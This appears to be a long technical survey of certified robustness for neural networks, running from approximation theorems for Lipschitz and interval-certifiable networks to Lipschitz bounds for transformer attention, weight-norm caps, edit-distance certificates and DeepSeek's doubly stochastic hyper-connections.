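Certified networks could lag behind unconstrained ones for three reasons. An accurate, certifiable network may not exist. One may exist but need more parameters than anyone has tried. Or one may exist at a practical size, but training fails to find it. A disappointing training run is consistent with all three, so experiments can't easily tell them apart, but theorems can rule some of them out.

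### Rescaling an ordinary classifier

A 1-Lipschitz network can't compute y = 3x, because the slope is greater than 1. For classification, this limit matters less than it seems. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin et al., 2021) points out that dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function. The highest score stays the highest, so every prediction stays the same and the constraint alone doesn't reduce accuracy.

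But the margins shrink by the same factor L, so the certificates may be tiny. Large certificates require a function that uses the full slope of 1 between the inputs and the decision boundary. Whether a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers can produce every such function depends on the type of layer.

### Why plain ReLU stacks fail on the absolute value

The absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. A ReLU network can compute it as

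|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

But mapping x to (x, −x) stretches distances by √2, and the final addition can stretch them by √2 again. Dividing each layer by √2 to meet the constraint gives |x|/2, which is half as steep as allowed.

Adding layers can't fully fix this. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) studies networks whose layers all have a spectral norm of at most 1 and whose activations, such as ReLU, act on each unit separately and never decrease. It proves that such a network must be linear if its slope is exactly 1 almost everywhere. A ReLU that is off blocks part of the slope, and later layers can't amplify what remains. To keep the full slope, every unit that affects the output must stay on, which makes the network linear.

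Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, this is the MaxMin activation of the 1-Lipschitz image classifiers. It computes the absolute value exactly:

1. A linear layer sends x to (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. MaxMin puts the larger value first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. A final layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 returns |x|.

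Both linear layers have norm 1. Anil and colleagues tested networks on cone-shaped functions with 512 inputs, where a perfect fit scores 1. A seven-layer ReLU network scored 0.49, a seven-layer MaxMin network scored 0.88, and a three-layer network that sorted all its values at once scored 1.00.

### From maxima and minima to every 1-Lipschitz function

To show that GroupSort networks suffice in general, Anil and colleagues adapted a classical result, the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Take a family of 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed, bounded set of inputs, and suppose that

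- for any two functions in the family, their maximum and minimum also belong to it, and
- for any two inputs, and any two target values no further apart than the inputs are, some function in the family takes those values at those inputs.

Then the family contains functions as close as desired to every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

The proof starts with a target function h and a fixed input x. For every other input y, the family contains a function that equals h at both x and y. Near y, that function can't be much below h. The maximum of finitely many such functions is therefore nowhere much below h, and it still equals h at x. Taking the minimum of these maxima over enough choices of x removes the places where they are too high.

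A single linear layer can match any two permitted values, and sorting the outputs of two networks gives their maximum and minimum. Running the two networks side by side is the difficult part, because two layers of norm 1 that receive the same input can together stretch it by √2. Anil and colleagues therefore limited the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit, instead of the spectral norm, in every layer after the first. Their theorem covers ℓ2 distances between inputs, but they left open whether it holds for networks with spectral-norm limits, such as those built from orthogonal layers.

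ReLU also works with a different arrangement of layers. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied residual layers of the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b),

which are 1-Lipschitz when τ is between 0 and 2/‖W‖². With W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), b = 0 and τ = 2, such a layer turns (1, 3) into (3, 1) and leaves (3, 1) unchanged. It is MaxMin built from one ReLU. Murari and colleagues proved that networks of these layers can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function. If constrained linear layers separate the residual ones, a width of d + 3 is enough for d inputs, or 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image. The version without those extra layers leaves the norm of its first layer unlimited. Earlier robust classifiers of this type limit that norm to 1, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

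A classifier usually has one output per label, and Brau and colleagues know of no general theorem for several outputs. In principle, a designer can get around this by using a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each label. A perturbation of length r could then lower the highest score by r and raise the second-highest by r, so a margin of m between them would certify a radius of m/2 instead of m/√2. This workaround therefore reduces each certified radius by at most about 29% and requires extra networks.

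The newest result of this kind concerns transformers, whose standard attention has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) replaces standard attention with an operation that takes a weighted average of the transformed context and subtracts a limited multiple of it from the token being processed. The paper proves that the resulting transformers can approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in that token and Lipschitz in the context, with any chosen constant, however many tokens the context contains.

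This is only an existence result. The safe step size in each layer depends on how large that layer's inputs can become, which Furuya and colleagues say is difficult to estimate. A language model must also score every token in its vocabulary, and using a separate network for each token would be impractical.

### Classes that lie apart

An accurate classifier with useful certificates exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. Suppose every cat image is at least a distance s from every dog image, and let

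f(x) = ½ · (distance from x to the nearest dog − distance from x to the nearest cat).

Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so f is 1-Lipschitz. On a cat image, the distance to the nearest cat is zero and f is at least s/2. On a dog image, f is at most −s/2, so the sign of f always gives the correct label. With a single score, the certified radius is |f(x)|, so every image has a certified radius of at least s/2. Béthune and colleagues proved that a GroupSort network can also reach 100% accuracy on any two separated classes, and they cite evidence that the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are separated.

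The boundary between classes can be as complicated as necessary, because the Lipschitz constraint limits only how steeply the score changes across the boundary. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce a boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve. Another 1-Lipschitz network reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

No design can correctly certify both images in the closest pair from different classes at a radius above s/2. If a cat and a dog are 0.2 apart, the image halfway between them is 0.1 from both. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it can't correctly certify both originals at radius 0.1. If the classes overlap, even perfect clean accuracy is impossible. A 1-Lipschitz network can still approximate the best possible classifier, but its certified radii shrink to zero near the overlap.

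Closeness in this sense probably explains little of the gap on ImageNet. Certifying two images with different labels at 36/255 requires them to be more than 0.28 apart. Two photographs of 224 × 224 pixels that differ by one brightness level in every value are 1.52 apart. Except for near-duplicates with different labels, images from different ImageNet classes should easily meet the requirement.

The harder problem is that the formula for f needs every possible image of a cat or dog. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each new image the label of the closest training image. This classifier labels every training image correctly but has no guarantee of accuracy on new ones.

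### Networks that interval analysis can bound

With interval bounds, the choice of network matters even when the function stays the same. The two-unit network from the beginning, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), has a true range of [0, 1] for x between −1 and 1, but interval analysis gives [−1, 2]. On the same inputs,

1 − ReLU(−x)

is the same function. Here −x lies in [−1, 1], its ReLU lies in [0, 1], and the result lies in [0, 1], which is exact.

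*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded set and any error δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function within δ. The network's interval bounds on every box of inputs are also within δ of the function's true range.

The construction cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from "bumps", small networks that output 1 inside one box of a grid and fall to 0 before the next grid points. It clips the sum of the bumps at 1 so that no slice can contribute more than its own height, which keeps errors from accumulating across the network. Only the few slices near the top and bottom of the true range can be imprecise.

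The theorem means that for any accurate and robust network, there is another that behaves almost identically and that interval analysis can certify. But that network may be too large to build. A grid with just two points along each of the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image has about 10⁹²⁵ points.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most common activations. It also showed that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can rewrite every network this way. If one could, a single interval pass through the rewritten network would quickly give the approximate range of the original, and finding that range is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't exclude a method that works for the networks people train.

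### Why exactness is harder

This result is compatible with the theorem of Mirman and colleagues about three points, because it allows a small error chosen in advance and the theorem allows none. The points lie at −2, 0 and 2 on a line, with alternating labels, and the theorem says that no single network can be certified with intervals for every radius below 1. For any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99, there are gaps between the regions, and the construction with bumps gives a network that intervals can certify. A larger radius leaves narrower gaps and may need a different network. Certified accuracy always refers to a fixed radius, so the theorem doesn't limit it directly.

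They proved a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. In their setup, points sit two units apart with alternating labels, and each needs a certificate of radius α. Once there are 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), or nine for α = 0.5, interval analysis cannot certify all of them for any such network. Each time the network's output changes direction, it needs units whose slopes oppose earlier ones, and interval analysis adds the sizes of those slopes instead of letting them cancel. A network with one hidden layer can classify all the points robustly, so the obstacle is the proof method. Baader, Mirman and Vechev avoid it by using more layers.

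Tighter relaxations are exact for more functions. The table combines results from *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) with a later result for multi-neuron relaxations. "Yes" means that every piecewise linear function of that kind can be represented by a ReLU network whose bounds are exact on every box.

| Relaxation | One input, never decreasing or never increasing | One input, convex | One input, any shape | Several inputs |
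|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepPoly | Yes | Yes | Open | No |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open | No |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The triangle relaxation is the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately, but it cannot exactly bound the maximum of two numbers. A network can compute max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b). If a and b are between 0 and 1, then a − b is between −1 and 1, so the relaxation bounds ReLU(a − b) above by (a − b + 1)/2. The upper bound on the maximum is then (a + b + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when a and b are both 1, although the true maximum is 1. No other finite ReLU network for this function makes the relaxation exact either.

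Multi-neuron relaxations solve this by bounding several quantities together. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that even these can be arbitrarily loose on a badly chosen network, but that adding a polynomial number of suitable ReLUs, without changing the function, makes them exact. Multi-neuron bounds still take far more computation than intervals, which makes them hard to use in training.

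### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Most of these existence theorems give no useful limit on size. An ordinary network needs only one hidden layer to approximate any continuous function, and *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) proves that three layers are enough for Lipschitz networks that sort all of a layer's values at once. But such shallow networks may have to be extremely wide. The narrow networks of Murari and colleagues take k − 1 residual layers to compute the maximum of k linear functions, and nobody knows how many linear pieces an accurate image classifier needs.

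A lower limit comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training points with d coordinates each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

√(nd/p).

Fitting n data points in d dimensions takes about n parameters, but the network's Lipschitz constant is then about √d. Lowering the constant to about 1 takes nd parameters, d times as many.

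The law has three assumptions:

- **Well-behaved parameters.** They can't be astronomically large, and small changes to them must change the function only slightly.
- **Isoperimetry.** On the data, any function with a small Lipschitz constant must stay close to its average almost everywhere. This holds for high-dimensional Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere, and the data may also be a mixture of such distributions.
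- **Noise.** The labels must be partly random, and the model must fit them more closely than the noise level allows a perfect predictor to.

The proof first considers a single fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. Isoperimetry implies that the function takes nearly the same value at most points, so the chance that it fits n random labels of 1 and −1 is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the law that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

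The limit can't be raised much, since n(d + 1) parameters are enough to store n training points of dimension d with their labels and place a smooth bump around each point. This construction memorizes the data, so the limit applies to fitting the training set, not to accuracy on new images. Training a small network to imitate a large one doesn't avoid the limit unless the large one is exponentially bigger.

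For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke set n to 14 million, the number of images in the full collection. Because photographs don't vary freely in all of their roughly 200,000 values, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension about 100 times smaller. The law then requires 10 to 100 billion parameters, and they suggest that robust ImageNet models may not exist yet because networks are too small. They call this discussion highly speculative.

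The estimate depends heavily on the dataset's size and effective dimension. The usual 1,000-class benchmark has only about 1.3 million training images, so an effective dimension of 2,000 gives 2.6 billion parameters, close to the two billion in the largest LipNeXt. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimated dimension of about 40, which would give 52 million parameters, though they warn that such estimates may not suit this purpose. We therefore can't use the law to tell whether today's certified networks are too small.

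The theory also requires fewer parameters when the certified radius is small. It scales the data so that typical distances between inputs are about 1, while certified radii such as 36/255 are tiny compared with the distance between two photographs. Such small radii allow much steeper functions, and a function ten times as steep needs only a hundredth as many parameters, though any fit requires at least roughly n.

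The law also depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for general data, about n parameters may be enough, where n is the number of training examples. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for general bounded data grows only as n^(1/d), where d is the number of values in each example. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound hardly changes with the amount of data. The law doesn't apply to models whose training stops before they fit the noise. These may include many large language models, which are usually trained with few passes over their text.

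### What is left for training

When classes are separated and the radius is fixed, no theorem here rules out an accurate, certifiable classifier. The theorems do rule out some ways of building one, such as plain ReLU networks with norm limits that keep the full slope, or a fast procedure that makes every robust network provable with intervals. The measured accuracy gaps must therefore come largely from size, data and training, except where images with different labels are too close together.

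The training objective causes some of the accuracy loss. A 1-Lipschitz network can't raise its scores without limit, so it can't bring cross-entropy to zero, and the loss function keeps rewarding larger margins even when that means misclassifying some examples. Béthune and colleagues show that multiplying the scores by a constant before computing the loss controls this trade-off. With a suitable constant, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images. Training only for the largest average certificate, counting wrong predictions as negative, can produce a classifier barely better than random guessing, even when the classes don't overlap.

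Generalization is harder to fix by adjusting the loss. Prach and Lampert found on CIFAR-10 that a good certified fit to the training images doesn't carry over to new ones. A network that also certifies new images may exist, but the approximation theorems don't show how much data or compute would be needed to find it.

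## Lipschitz bounds in transformers and language models

LipNeXt, the largest certified image network, does not use attention because nobody has a simple Lipschitz bound for attention. Nearly all current language models are transformers built around attention, so a certified language model needs either a version of attention with a known bound or a replacement for it.

### How attention amplifies small changes

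A transformer keeps one vector of numbers for each token. An attention layer updates each vector with information from the others. Fixed weight matrices turn every vector into a query, a key and a value, each with d entries. To update one token's vector, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key and divides the results by √d. Softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to its score. The output is the average of all the values using these weights.

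Self-attention computes a weighted average whose weights depend on the input, unlike those of a linear layer. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this makes the slope unbounded. The proof works even if each vector is a single number and the queries, keys and values all equal that number.

If three tokens have values 0, 100 and −100, the first token's attention scores are all 0, so its output is the plain average of the three values, 0. Raising the first token to 0.1 changes its scores to 0.01, 10 and −10, which moves nearly all the weight to the second token and raises the output to 99.995. The output's slope at zero is 6,667, which is the variance of the three values plus 1/3. This slope grows without limit as the other two tokens move further apart.

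Limiting the size of the inputs makes the constant finite. Luo and colleagues list several bounds for this case. According to one of them, if there are n tokens of length at most R and the weight matrices contribute factors of 1, the constant is at most

√3 · √((4n + 1)R⁴ + n).

For 1,000 tokens, this is about 122 when R = 1 and about 11,000 when R = 10. These figures are for a single layer, and the constants of successive layers multiply. Kim and colleagues also point out that the size of each layer's inputs depends on the weights of earlier layers, which complicates the calculation for a deep network.

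### Changing the attention formula

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. In the example, the tokens at 100 and −100 then score about 10,000 below the first token's score for itself, so they get almost no weight. Moving the first token by 0.1 therefore moves its output by about 0.1. The method requires queries and keys to use the same weights, which guarantees that every token is at distance zero from itself. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that the bound no longer depends on the size of the inputs but still depends on the number of tokens, n. In the ℓ2 norm, it grows slightly faster than √n.

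Computing attention scores from distances instead of dot products did not by itself make the models much worse. Kim and colleagues trained models to predict the next character of newspaper text at a fixed learning rate. The best test loss was 1.017 with dot products and 1.008 with distances, and the dot-product model failed to train beyond 10 layers. Performance suffered more when they also divided each attention layer by its bound, so that its Lipschitz constant was at most 1. That version needed 16 layers to reach a loss of 1.029, while ordinary attention reached 1.032 with four. If the layers take similar amounts of compute, the bounded version needs about four times as much compute for a similar loss. Bounding the attention layers also doesn't give the whole network a small Lipschitz constant.

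*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses cosine similarity instead. It rescales queries, keys and values to a length of about 1, so larger inputs can't produce larger scores. A small constant ε in the denominator keeps the slope finite when a vector is close to zero. The paper's bound grows with the square of the number of tokens. With 100 tokens and every other quantity in the formula set to 1, the bound is 20,198.

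Another option is to divide the dot product by d instead of √d. If the entries of each query and key have a root mean square (RMS) of at most 1, their dot product is at most d, so every score lies between −1 and 1. With a further factor of 1/3, the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, provided its inputs stay within the same limit. But such a narrow range of scores prevents attention from concentrating on one token. Among 1,000 tokens, none can receive more than e²/(e² + 999), or 0.7%, of the weight. Multiplying the scores by a constant greater than 1 lets attention concentrate more, but it also raises the Lipschitz bound.

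The attention layer that Furuya and colleagues designed for their approximation theorem subtracts a multiple η of the weighted average from the token. When each token is a single number and the other tokens are fixed, the layer's slope is 1 − η · variance, which stays between −1 and 1 as long as η is at most 2 divided by the variance. With context values of 100 and −100, η can be at most 0.0002, so allowing large inputs leaves the layer with little influence on the token. Furuya and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, by anonymous authors, that builds a 1-Lipschitz attention layer from a similar idea.

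### Residual sums and normalization

Transformers also amplify differences outside attention. Each block has a residual connection, x + f(x), which can double a difference when f has a Lipschitz constant of 1. After 24 such additions, the bound is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. With the weighted average (23/24)x + (1/24)f(x), the bound stays at 1. LipsFormer instead multiplies f by a small factor, initially 0.1 or 0.2. A fixed factor of 0.1 would give a bound of 1.1²⁴, or about 10.

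Layer normalization has the same problem as batch normalization, since it divides each token's vector by the spread of its entries. Implementations usually add a small constant to the variance, which keeps the slope finite. If that constant is 10⁻⁶, the value Menon and colleagues mention for a related operation, the layer can still amplify differences about 1,000 times. Qi and colleagues replaced layer normalization with CenterNorm, which only subtracts the mean.

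After Qi and colleagues modified two small vision transformers, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.3% to 82.7% for Swin-Tiny and from 82.7% to 83.5% for CSWin-Tiny. These results suggest that replacing the components doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But Qi and colleagues wanted stable training, and they limited the Lipschitz constant only at the start. A certificate requires keeping the weights small throughout training, and they didn't test how that affects accuracy.

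### Capping weight norms during training

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance transformers lose when a Lipschitz bound is enforced. They used averaged residual sums and attention scaled by 1/d, removed layer normalization, and capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.

Their choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, made a large difference. One update with the usual optimizer, AdamW, can raise a matrix's norm by an unpredictable amount, while one with Muon, a newer optimizer, can raise it by at most the learning rate η. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all weights by a fraction λη at each step. With Muon, a matrix of norm w therefore grows by at most η and shrinks by about ληw, so its norm can't grow past 1/λ, which is 10 for λ = 0.1.

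Newhouse and colleagues compared seven methods, which differ in how they treat a matrix's stretching factors:

- **Weight decay** shrinks all of them by the same proportion.
- **Spectral weight decay** shrinks only the largest.
- **Spectral normalization** divides the whole matrix by the largest factor, which also shrinks the small ones.
- **Stiefel projection** pushes all of them toward 1, which makes the matrix nearly orthogonal.
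- **Spectral hammer** sets the largest factor to the limit. Others may exceed the limit in the same step, so there is no guarantee.
- **Spectral soft cap** replaces each factor s with t = s − αs³ and then t with t + αt³. With α = 0.1, a factor of 1 falls to 0.973, while a factor of 0.1 changes by only a few parts in a million.
- **Spectral hard cap** approximates a sharp cutoff, which leaves every factor below the limit unchanged.

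The soft cap needs only matrix multiplications, so it avoids computing the individual factors, which is slow. Newhouse and colleagues choose α so that the shrinkage cancels the largest growth that one Muon step can cause.

Across 1,600 small image classifiers and 800 transformers with two million parameters, Muon consistently gave both a lower loss and a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW. In a closer comparison on CIFAR-10, only spectral normalization and the two caps came within one percentage point of the accuracy of Muon with ordinary weight decay. One classifier with a bound of 15.2 matched the 45% clean accuracy of an AdamW-trained classifier with a bound of 7,618.8 and kept more of its accuracy under attack.

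A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned. The result still shows that a transformer with a small bound can perform well on an easy language task.

### Results at 145 million parameters

Accuracy fell much more on general internet text. The table shows next-token accuracy for models about the size of the smallest GPT-2. An activation is the output of a unit inside the network.

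| Model | Cap on weight norms | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | None | 0.7 billion | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | None | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Capped, spectral normalization | 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Capped, soft cap | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Capped, spectral normalization | 16 | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

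The model with a bound of 10 had a loss of 5.05, compared with 3.28 for the standard transformer. These losses correspond to the uncertainty of choosing evenly among 156 and 27 tokens, respectively. The model with a cap of 16 matched the standard transformer but needed four times as many training tokens. Without a cap, the modified architecture failed to train.

The bound rises quickly because the caps multiply within and across blocks. A block with two matrices of norm 8 can have a constant of 64. Even when the block is averaged into the residual sum with a weight of 1/24, it multiplies the bound by (23 + 64)/24, or about 3.6. Over 24 such blocks, the bound reaches about 3 × 10¹³. Attention blocks add more because their constant also grows with the size of the activations, which a cap above 1 no longer controls. The 145-million-parameter results include no bounds between 10 and 10¹⁰⁵, so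 they don't show how much accuracy a bound of, say, 1,000 would allow.

Newhouse and colleagues also made a small error in the bound. They divide the activation function by its steepest slope, 1.1289, but their formula for fully connected blocks then divides by 1.1289 again. Correcting this would raise the bound of 10 by about 6%.

Even a bound of 10 gives weak certificates. Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by their RMS over all the entries of a vector, and a model with GPT-2's vocabulary outputs 50,257 scores. If the top token leads by one point, moving the top two scores by half a point each erases the lead, and the RMS of that change is only 0.003. The certificate covers input changes up to a tenth of that, or 0.0003. Replacing a token with an unrelated one changes its vector by an RMS of about 1.4, if both vectors have an RMS of 1. A certificate based on only the two leading scores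 could cover changes several times larger, but probably still far too small to include a changed word.

### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ measures

The true Lipschitz constant of the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ may be far smaller. The calculation assumes that a single input change can make every block amplify as much as its weights allow, and it makes a similar worst-case assumption about the size of the activations. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation exceeded 160, which Newhouse and colleagues take as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case.

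This is suggestive, but small activations don't imply small slopes. The function sin(1,000,000x) never exceeds 1, yet its slope reaches a million. A batch of ordinary text may also miss the most sensitive input.

A stronger reason to doubt the number is that real text can produce only the vectors that belong to tokens. Suppose these vectors are all at least 0.001 apart and every output score lies between −1,000 and 1,000. Replacing one token then changes the vector by at least 0.001 and any score by at most 2,000, so the score changes by at most two million times as much as the vector. The exact figures would differ for a real model, but no plausible ones come near 10²⁶⁴, so a slope that steep could occur only at vectors that no text produces.

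A local bound has to hold only near one prompt, and it could be much tighter because it can use the activations that prompt produces. One bound that Luo and colleagues review includes a factor for how evenly attention is spread. The factor is 0.5 if two tokens share the weight equally, 0.02 if one of them has 99%, and zero if one has all of it. A layer that puts nearly all its attention on one token can therefore have a small local slope. But the bound must hold for every input in the neighborhood, and the neighborhood can grow from layer to layer. To keep the total bound at 10 over 24 residual additions, each addition may amplify differences by only about 10% on average, whereas a total of 10²⁶⁴ allows a factor of 10¹¹ each time.

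Tighter bounds might also improve accuracy. Every weight norm in the model with a bound of 10 had to stay at 1, partly because the calculation doesn't account for cancellation between layers. If a tighter bound took little enough computation to use in training, a model might be able to have larger weights with the same guarantee. Newhouse and colleagues leave tighter bounds to future work.

### Certified vision transformers

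For images, we can compare certified accuracy directly using results that Menon and colleagues collected at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. CertViT is a transformer with distance-based attention. Their network, LipShiFT, keeps the general layout of a vision transformer but replaces attention with shifts of some channels. LiResNet is a residual network without attention. All have between 41 and 91 million parameters. The table shows their clean and certified accuracy in percent.

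| Dataset | CertViT | LipShiFT | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.1 / 33.1 | 73.6 / 65.2 | 87.0 / 78.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 44.5 / 35.8 | 62.1 / 50.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 36.3 / 2.3 | 36.2 / 28.1 | 48.4 / 37.0 |

CertViT and LipShiFT have similar clean accuracy, but LipShiFT certifies far more images. The comparison isn't controlled, since the training methods also differ, but it fits the theory that attention makes useful bounds hard to obtain.

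LipShiFT's certified figures may be slightly too high. Menon and colleagues multiply its computed Lipschitz constant by 1 minus the dropout rate to account for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. This is valid only if the trained network scales down its activations by the same factor, and common software doesn't do that.

As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. Some recent language-model research also uses Lipschitz constraints to improve performance. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that a Lipschitz-constrained optimizer helps language models learn "impossible languages", artificial languages with rules unlike those of any human language.

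### Measuring the distance between texts

A certificate for a language model also needs a meaningful distance between inputs. Distances between token vectors are convenient, but people change text by adding, removing and replacing characters or words. Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another, so the distance from "cat" to "cart" is 1.

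Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, built the first Lipschitz certificate for Levenshtein distance. Their method, LipsLev, represents each character as a vector and, inside the network, uses a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the distance, and replacing one adds the distance between the old vector and the new one. Each edit to the text therefore adds a limited amount to the distance at the first layer.

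A convolution combines several neighboring characters, so one edit affects several of its outputs. Its Lipschitz constant is the sum of the norms of the kernel's weight matrices, one for each position. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a limit G on how much one edit can change the margin between two labels. Dividing the margin by G and rounding down gives the number of certified edits. During training, the method divides each layer by its constant, which keeps G at or below 1, so a margin of 2.7 certifies at least two edits.

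The table shows results for a network with one convolutional layer that sorts news articles by topic with 74.8% clean accuracy. Exhaustive checking runs the network on every possible edited text.

| Method | Certified for one edit | Certified for two edits | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive checking | 62.1% | Too slow | 29 s |
| Interval bounds | 29.1% | Not supported | 32 s |
| LipsLev | 38.8% | 13.9% | 0.01 s |

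For one edit, exhaustive checking gives the exact number of robust texts, and LipsLev fails to certify over a third of them. Exhaustive checking is impractical for two edits, because a text can have more than 85,000 single edits and thus billions of pairs. A two-edit attack left 46.5% of texts correctly classified, so the true share of robust texts lies between the 13.9% that LipsLev certifies and 46.5%.

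The constraint also reduced clean accuracy. When classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, the constrained network reached 66.6% accuracy on validation data, compared with 87.2% for an ordinarily trained network of the same kind, which had no certificates. Giving every sentence the same label scored 55.7%. *CERT-ED* (2024) instead uses randomized smoothing to derive probabilistic edit-distance certificates.

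Abad Rocamora and colleagues list three obstacles to extending their method to transformers. First, attention has no global Lipschitz bound. Second, transformers that take single characters as input do poorly on some tasks. Third, most language models use a tokenizer, which groups characters into tokens before they reach the network. Changing one character can change several tokens, so a certificate would also need a bound for the tokenizer.

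Edit distance also doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Replacing one letter turns "this is now legal" into "this is not legal", and a good model should respond to that change. A paraphrase can replace almost every character and still call for the same answer. Certifying robustness to a few edits makes sense for typos and for misspellings meant to evade a filter. For most other uses of a language model, nobody has found a distance that is small exactly when the answer should stay the same.

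## Norm constraints that large language models already use

Nobody has certified a large language model at a useful radius, but some developers already limit norms inside their models to stabilize training. The layer-by-layer amplification that makes Lipschitz bounds huge can also make signals or gradients grow uncontrollably during training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, provides the clearest example of these limits.

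### Parallel residual streams

Ordinary residual connections, x + F(x), carry each layer's input x unchanged to the last layer. Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, replace this single stream with several parallel ones, usually four. Each layer reads a weighted sum of the streams, computes one output and adds it to every stream with a separate write weight. It also mixes the old streams with a small matrix H:

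new streams = H · (old streams) + (write weights) · F(weighted sum of old streams).

F stays the same size, so the additional arithmetic is small.

Mixing removes the unchanged path, because the first layer's streams now pass through the product of all the later mixing matrices. A matrix with rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) multiplies two equal streams by 1.1, so 60 of them in a row multiply the streams by about 300. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest row and column sums of this product in a DeepSeek model with 27 billion parameters. These sums peaked at about 3,000, which an average gain of about 14% per layer is enough to reach over 60 layers. The model's training loss jumped around step 12,000.

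### Sinkhorn normalization

DeepSeek's solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), makes H doubly stochastic, meaning it has no negative entries and every row and column sums to 1. The spectral norm of a nonnegative matrix is at most the square root of the product of its largest row sum and largest column sum, so H's is at most 1. Products of doubly stochastic matrices are also doubly stochastic, so the same bound holds for their product across any number of layers.

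The network computes raw values for H from the current streams and exponentiates them to make them positive. It then repeatedly divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum, a procedure called Sinkhorn normalization. Suppose exponentiation gives [4, 1; 1, 1]:

| Step | Matrix | Row sums | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [4, 1; 1, 1] | 5, 2 | 5, 2 |
| Divide columns | [0.800, 0.500; 0.200, 0.500] | 1.300, 0.700 | 1, 1 |
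| Divide rows | [0.615, 0.385; 0.286, 0.714] | 1, 1 | 0.901, 1.099 |
| Divide columns | [0.683, 0.350; 0.317, 0.650] | 1.033, 0.967 | 1, 1 |
| Divide rows | [0.661, 0.339; 0.328, 0.672] | 1, 1 | 0.989, 1.011 |
| Limit | [2/3, 1/3; 1/3, 2/3] | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The final matrix turns streams with values 9 and 3 into 7 and 5. Their average stays at 6, while the difference between them shrinks from 6 to 2.

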